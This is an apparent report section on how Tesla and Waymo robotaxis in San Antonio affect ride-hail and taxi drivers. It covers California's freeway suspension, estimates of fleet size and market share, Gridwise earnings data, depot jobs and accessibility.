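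Waymo had no permanent fix as of 30 November and is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. California wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the order. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the restriction stays until Waymo shows that its corrections work, and the department has set no date for a decision.

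Waymo's suspension of freeway trips did not affect riders in San Antonio, where it had never offered them. But those riders will probably wait longer for freeway service, because Waymo is unlikely to start it in a new city before resuming it in the old ones. Going without freeways is a modest inconvenience within Waymo's 59-square-mile zone. It would matter much more if Waymo wanted to match Tesla's service area, where a trip from downtown to the northern part of Loop 1604 takes more than twice as long on surface streets.

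Tesla could gain an advantage over Waymo if its cars can handle San Antonio's highways. The California order doesn't apply to Tesla, because it has no driverless service in that state. Texas could impose a similar ban on safety grounds only if Tesla's cars met the state's serious-injury threshold. But Tesla would be taking on highway driving, which Waymo has now had to give up twice in one year despite having far more driverless miles.

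## What it means for people who drive for a living

Nobody seems to have measured how robotaxis affect drivers' incomes in San Antonio. Tesla and Waymo probably have too few cars there to change most drivers' earnings much, but a few hundred more could. The best evidence comes from cities where Waymo already has fleets of that size.

### How robotaxis affect a driver's pay

Uber and Lyft generally pay drivers by the trip, so hourly income works out as:

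hourly income = trips per hour × pay per trip − costs per hour

A driver who completes 1.5 trips an hour at $19 each and spends $7 an hour on fuel, wear and extra insurance would keep $21.50 an hour. Uber drivers in Chicago, Philadelphia and Portland, Oregon, kept $21 to $23 an hour in 2024, according to HR&Advisors' *Uber Rideshare Driver Earnings and Benchmarking Study* (2025), which Uber paid for.

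If robotaxis take 5% of the trips and drivers keep working the same hours, they will wait longer between trips. Their income after costs will fall by 5% to 7%, depending on how much fuel they save while waiting. Some drivers will then cut their hours or quit, which leaves more trips for the rest. Hourly pay could eventually recover, but fewer people would be earning it, so a study that tracks only hourly pay can miss part of the harm.

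Robotaxis can also push fares down. In a San Francisco price comparison in The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*, a newsletter for drivers, Tesla's rides with employees at the wheel averaged $8.17. But Tesla's riders waited an average of 15.3 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for Uber's. Uber has little reason to match a low fare if few people can get a car at that price.

Robotaxis could help drivers if they lead people to take more rides of every kind. *Beyond Automation* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) studied riders on an Asian ride-hailing platform who were willing to take either a robotaxi or a car with a human driver. They got whichever was available, so the assignment was close to random. Those who got a robotaxi later took 23.2% more rides a week, and 10.2% more of the rides for which they hadn't requested a robotaxi.

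Some of that increase came from riders switching from competing apps, and the study didn't measure drivers' pay. It also covers a platform that offers both driverless and human-driven rides, whereas Tesla and Waymo sell rides in San Antonio through their own apps. A customer who enjoys one of those rides has no particular reason to use Uber for the next.

### Why fleet size matters more than the map

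San Antonio has no public count of ride-hailing trips, but a rough estimate is possible from the number of Uber drivers elsewhere. HR&A Advisors reported 4,325 drivers in an average month in Portland and 55,248 in Chicago. Adjusting for population gives about 4,700 drivers for the San Antonio metropolitan area at Portland's rate, or 15,900 at Chicago's. The estimate also assumes that:

- two thirds of a month's drivers work in any given week
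- each of them drives 22.5 hours a week, the Chicago average
- they complete 1.5 trips an hour
- Lyft adds a third to Uber's total

The result is roughly 20,000 to 70,000 trips a day. Only the weekly hours come from data, and the other three assumptions are guesses. For comparison, *TNCs Today*, a 2017 report from San Francisco's county transportation agency, estimated more than 170,000 trips on a typical weekday in that much denser city.

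Waymo's California fleets, its busiest, gave about 51,000 rides a day in September, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate that Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles. That works out to at most about 24 rides per car per day.

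| Fleet in San Antonio | Rides per day at 24 per car | Share of 20,000 trips | Share of 70,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Teslas | 480 | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| 20 Teslas and 36 Waymos | 1,344 | 6.7% | 1.9% |
| 300 cars, about Waymo's fleet in Austin | 7,200 | 36% | 10% |

The figure of 20 Teslas is an assumption. Drivers would lose fewer trips than the table shows, because some robotaxi riders would otherwise have driven themselves, taken a bus or stayed home.

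A bigger service area doesn't let the same cars carry more people. The 20 cars could complete at most about 25 rides an hour in Tesla's area and only about 31 in Waymo's much smaller one. The service area mostly determines which drivers are affected. If all 480 rides started downtown, drivers who wait there could lose a lot of business while those near Loop 1604 lost none.

Goldman Sachs forecast in 2025 that robotaxis could have about 8% of the US ride-hailing market within a few years, according to Fortune (2026). Serving that share of San Antonio's market would require only about 70 to 230 robotaxis.

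### Evidence from cities with many robotaxis

Robotaxis already have a larger share than that in some places. The data firm YipitData estimated that they took 15% of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix. *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site, gives those figures and puts Waymo's share as high as 19% in large cities. In San Francisco, people were ordering more Waymos than Lyfts by October 2025, according to KQED (2025).

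Most riders in Los Angeles still use human drivers. In a county survey by the USC Schaeffer Center, 5% of residents said they had used a robotaxi in the past year, while about 28% said they had taken a ride with a driver. Waymo could still have the 15% share of spending that YipitData found if its customers ride often, or if YipitData counted a smaller area than the county.

Most of the data on drivers' pay comes from Gridwise, a company that tracks drivers' earnings and sells the data. It has published three comparisons of robotaxi cities with other places. The first covered San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Austin, and the later two added Atlanta.

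| Period | What Gridwise measured | Robotaxi cities | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to July 2025 | Hourly pay | Down 3.8% to 6.9% | Up 1.0% in cities without robotaxis |
| Early 2024 to late 2025 | Trips per hour | Down 5.32% | Down 2.56% nationwide |
| Spring 2024 to spring 2026 | Share of the fare the platform keeps | Down 17.6% | Up 6.9% in the rest of the country |

The pay figures come from The Rideshare Guy and the trip figures from a press release by Gridwise Analytics (2026). Quartz reports that drivers in the second study earned slightly more per ride but had fewer rides, and that hourly base pay fell in three of the five cities.

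The newest study, Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, makes San Francisco look much better for drivers. The median platform fee there fell from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip while riders paid the same, and drivers earned 16% more per quarter. Uber and Lyft may have taken a smaller cut to keep drivers and riders as Waymo grew. But quarterly earnings also rise when drivers work longer hours, and the average can rise because the people who drove least have quit.

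Los Angeles drivers did worse. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026), which also uses Gridwise data, reports that they have worked fewer hours and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. They may have worked less because they couldn't find enough trips or because they chose other work.

Gridwise acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in these cities. Its public summary doesn't say how many drivers the data covers, and people who use an earnings tracker probably drive more than average. According to The Rideshare Guy, gig workers' earnings fell in 12 of 15 major metropolitan areas in 2025, so at least seven of the declines were outside Gridwise's five robotaxi cities.

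Uber gives a more optimistic account. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors in late 2025 that the company was growing more than twice as fast in Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta as in the rest of the US, and that human drivers' earnings in those cities had also outpaced the rest of the country (Molla, in *Uber says it's doing better in markets where it has autonomous vehicles*). Uber's investor materials also describe growth in human-driven trips in Austin and Atlanta, according to Streetsblog USA (2026).

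Uber and Gridwise could both be right about Austin. If more people drive, their combined earnings can rise while each earns less per hour, and it is unclear whether Khosrowshahi meant total or hourly earnings. Uber also has a strong interest in reassuring investors that robotaxis won't destroy its business. Its robotaxi partners may also have chosen cities that were already growing fast.

Robotaxis probably reduce drivers' trips per hour somewhat in the cities where they operate. The effect on drivers' pay is much less certain, since Uber and Lyft can offset some of the loss by taking a smaller cut of fares.

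### Drivers in San Antonio and Austin

The number of Uber and Lyft drivers in either city is not public. Uber had "thousands of drivers" in San Antonio by 2015, according to *The Final Countdown*, a company blog post (Debbee, 2015). Texas took over regulation of ride-hailing companies from its cities in 2017, and around that time Lyft said it had no plans to give San Antonio its data.

Most ride-hail drivers in San Antonio probably drive part-time. In a Lyft survey of its drivers there, which the San Antonio Report covered, 96% drove less than 20 hours a week. The survey is old and Lyft ran it to promote its business, but HR&A Advisors found a similar pattern in Chicago, where 70% of Uber drivers worked under 30 hours a week.

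At Chicago's rates, a loss of trips that cut income by 5% would cost the average part-time driver about $15 a week and the average full-time driver about $51 a week, or roughly $2,700 a year. HR&A's hourly figures leave out waiting time that doesn't lead to an accepted ride, so they won't include any such waiting that robotaxis cause.

San Antonio's taxi drivers were struggling before Tesla arrived. Mike Nazir, a driver for 12 years, told Gray and Esparza (2026), in *Independent taxi drivers fighting to stay traditional in San Antonio*, that the city once had about 900 taxis and now has 220. Linda Thomas, who runs her own cab, said she sometimes waits four to 10 hours for a customer. They spoke in June, when Waymo had suspended service because of flooding, so robotaxis weren't taking their customers that month. The drivers blamed rising insurance costs and city-set fares, and said many people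 think taxis disappeared when Yellow Cab went bankrupt.

Some veteran drivers in Austin told The Rideshare Guy that their earnings had fallen 30% to 40% since Waymo arrived. Waymo had a little over 100 cars there in September 2025. The estimate above is that 100 cars could take about 3% to 12% of trips in a metropolitan area the size of San Antonio's, and Austin's is only slightly smaller. So Waymo alone probably didn't cause losses as large as 40%, except perhaps for drivers who relied on the few neighborhoods it served.

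The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union wants robotaxi companies to pay 50 cents to $1 a ride into a fund for retraining and supporting drivers who lose work, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). Its members report lower pay and longer waits, but the union has no overall data. San Antonio couldn't impose such a fee unless state law changed. Even at $1 a ride, the 56 cars in the example would raise only about $490,000 a year.

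### What Uber and Lyft are doing

Uber is trying to become the app through which other companies' robotaxis find passengers. It plans to commit more than $10 billion to self-driving cars, mostly through stakes in its partners and support for their fleets, according to The Next Web. *Uber's Robotaxis Are Going Fully Driverless in the Bay Area* (Gil, 2026) reports that Uber, the carmaker Lucid and the self-driving company Nuro have begun testing without safety drivers in the Bay Area and expect to carry paying passengers early in 2027. Houston should follow by mid-2027 (Gil, 2026, *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi*). These plans don't mention San Antonio.

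In Austin, Waymo rides are available only through Uber's app, but Waymo plans to take bookings directly from January 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* (2026). Riders could then book a Waymo without seeing Uber's human drivers as an alternative.

Uber argues for combining robotaxis with human drivers because robotaxis are expensive to leave idle. It says Waymos on its network make 30% more trips per day than those on robotaxi-only apps, according to Axios' *Uber sees opportunity, not threat, in robotaxis* (2026). A company can keep a modest fleet busy all day and use human drivers to meet extra demand at peak times, such as Friday nights. That could suit someone who drives a few hours on weekends, but a full-time driver also needs fares at quieter times, such as Tuesday afternoons.

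How the app divides trips between robotaxis and drivers also matters. In a working paper by Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin, described in UCLA Anderson Review, a poorly managed mix of the two lowers drivers' income and worsens service. This result comes from a mathematical model, not data on actual drivers.

### Jobs at the depot

Robotaxis still need people to clean, charge and repair them. Lyft's Flexdrive unit planned to open a depot for Waymo cars in Nashville in October with about 70 workers, roughly half of them former Lyft drivers, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*.

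The cars replace far more work than the depot creates. Waymo had just over 100 cars in Nashville in September. If each car gives 24 rides a day and a human driver completes 1.5 trips an hour, 100 cars do the work of about 280 people driving 40 hours a week. The depot's 70 jobs would replace a quarter of those jobs, and probably less, since the depot may be large enough for a much bigger fleet.

Remote assistance adds few jobs. Waymo's California cars needed it 161,824 times from July through September, or about four times per 100 rides, according to Hubbard. Even if each request took five minutes, the work would fill only about 18 eight-hour shifts a day for more than 2,000 cars. Waymo also employs about half of its remote staff overseas.

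Robotaxis also create occasional gig work, such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Towing a stranded Waymo can pay as much as $80, according to Fortune (2026), but workers can spend up to an hour looking for the car. Tesla hasn't disclosed how many people it employs for the San Antonio service.

### Wheelchairs and smartphones

A standard Model Y has no ramp or lift. Someone who can move from a wheelchair to a car seat may be able to ride, but without a driver to help, they or a companion must fold and load the chair. Someone who must stay in the wheelchair can't use the car. Leah Kaplan, who worked on a George Washington University study of ride-hailing drivers, said it is easy to forget "all the other pieces that the driver was providing before" (GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025)).

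Ordinary ride-hailing often fails wheelchair users too. A federal appeals court ruled that Lyft doesn't have to provide wheelchair-accessible rides nationwide, according to The Rideshare Guy. But a robotaxi may be a considerable improvement for a blind passenger who can walk to the curb.

Tesla and Waymo both take bookings through an app, which is a problem for people without a smartphone. They can still phone for one of San Antonio's remaining taxis or find one at a cabstand. At the city's rate of $3.50 plus $2.70 a mile, a seven-mile trip costs $22.40. If robotaxis take enough of the taxis' other customers, taxis could become harder to find.
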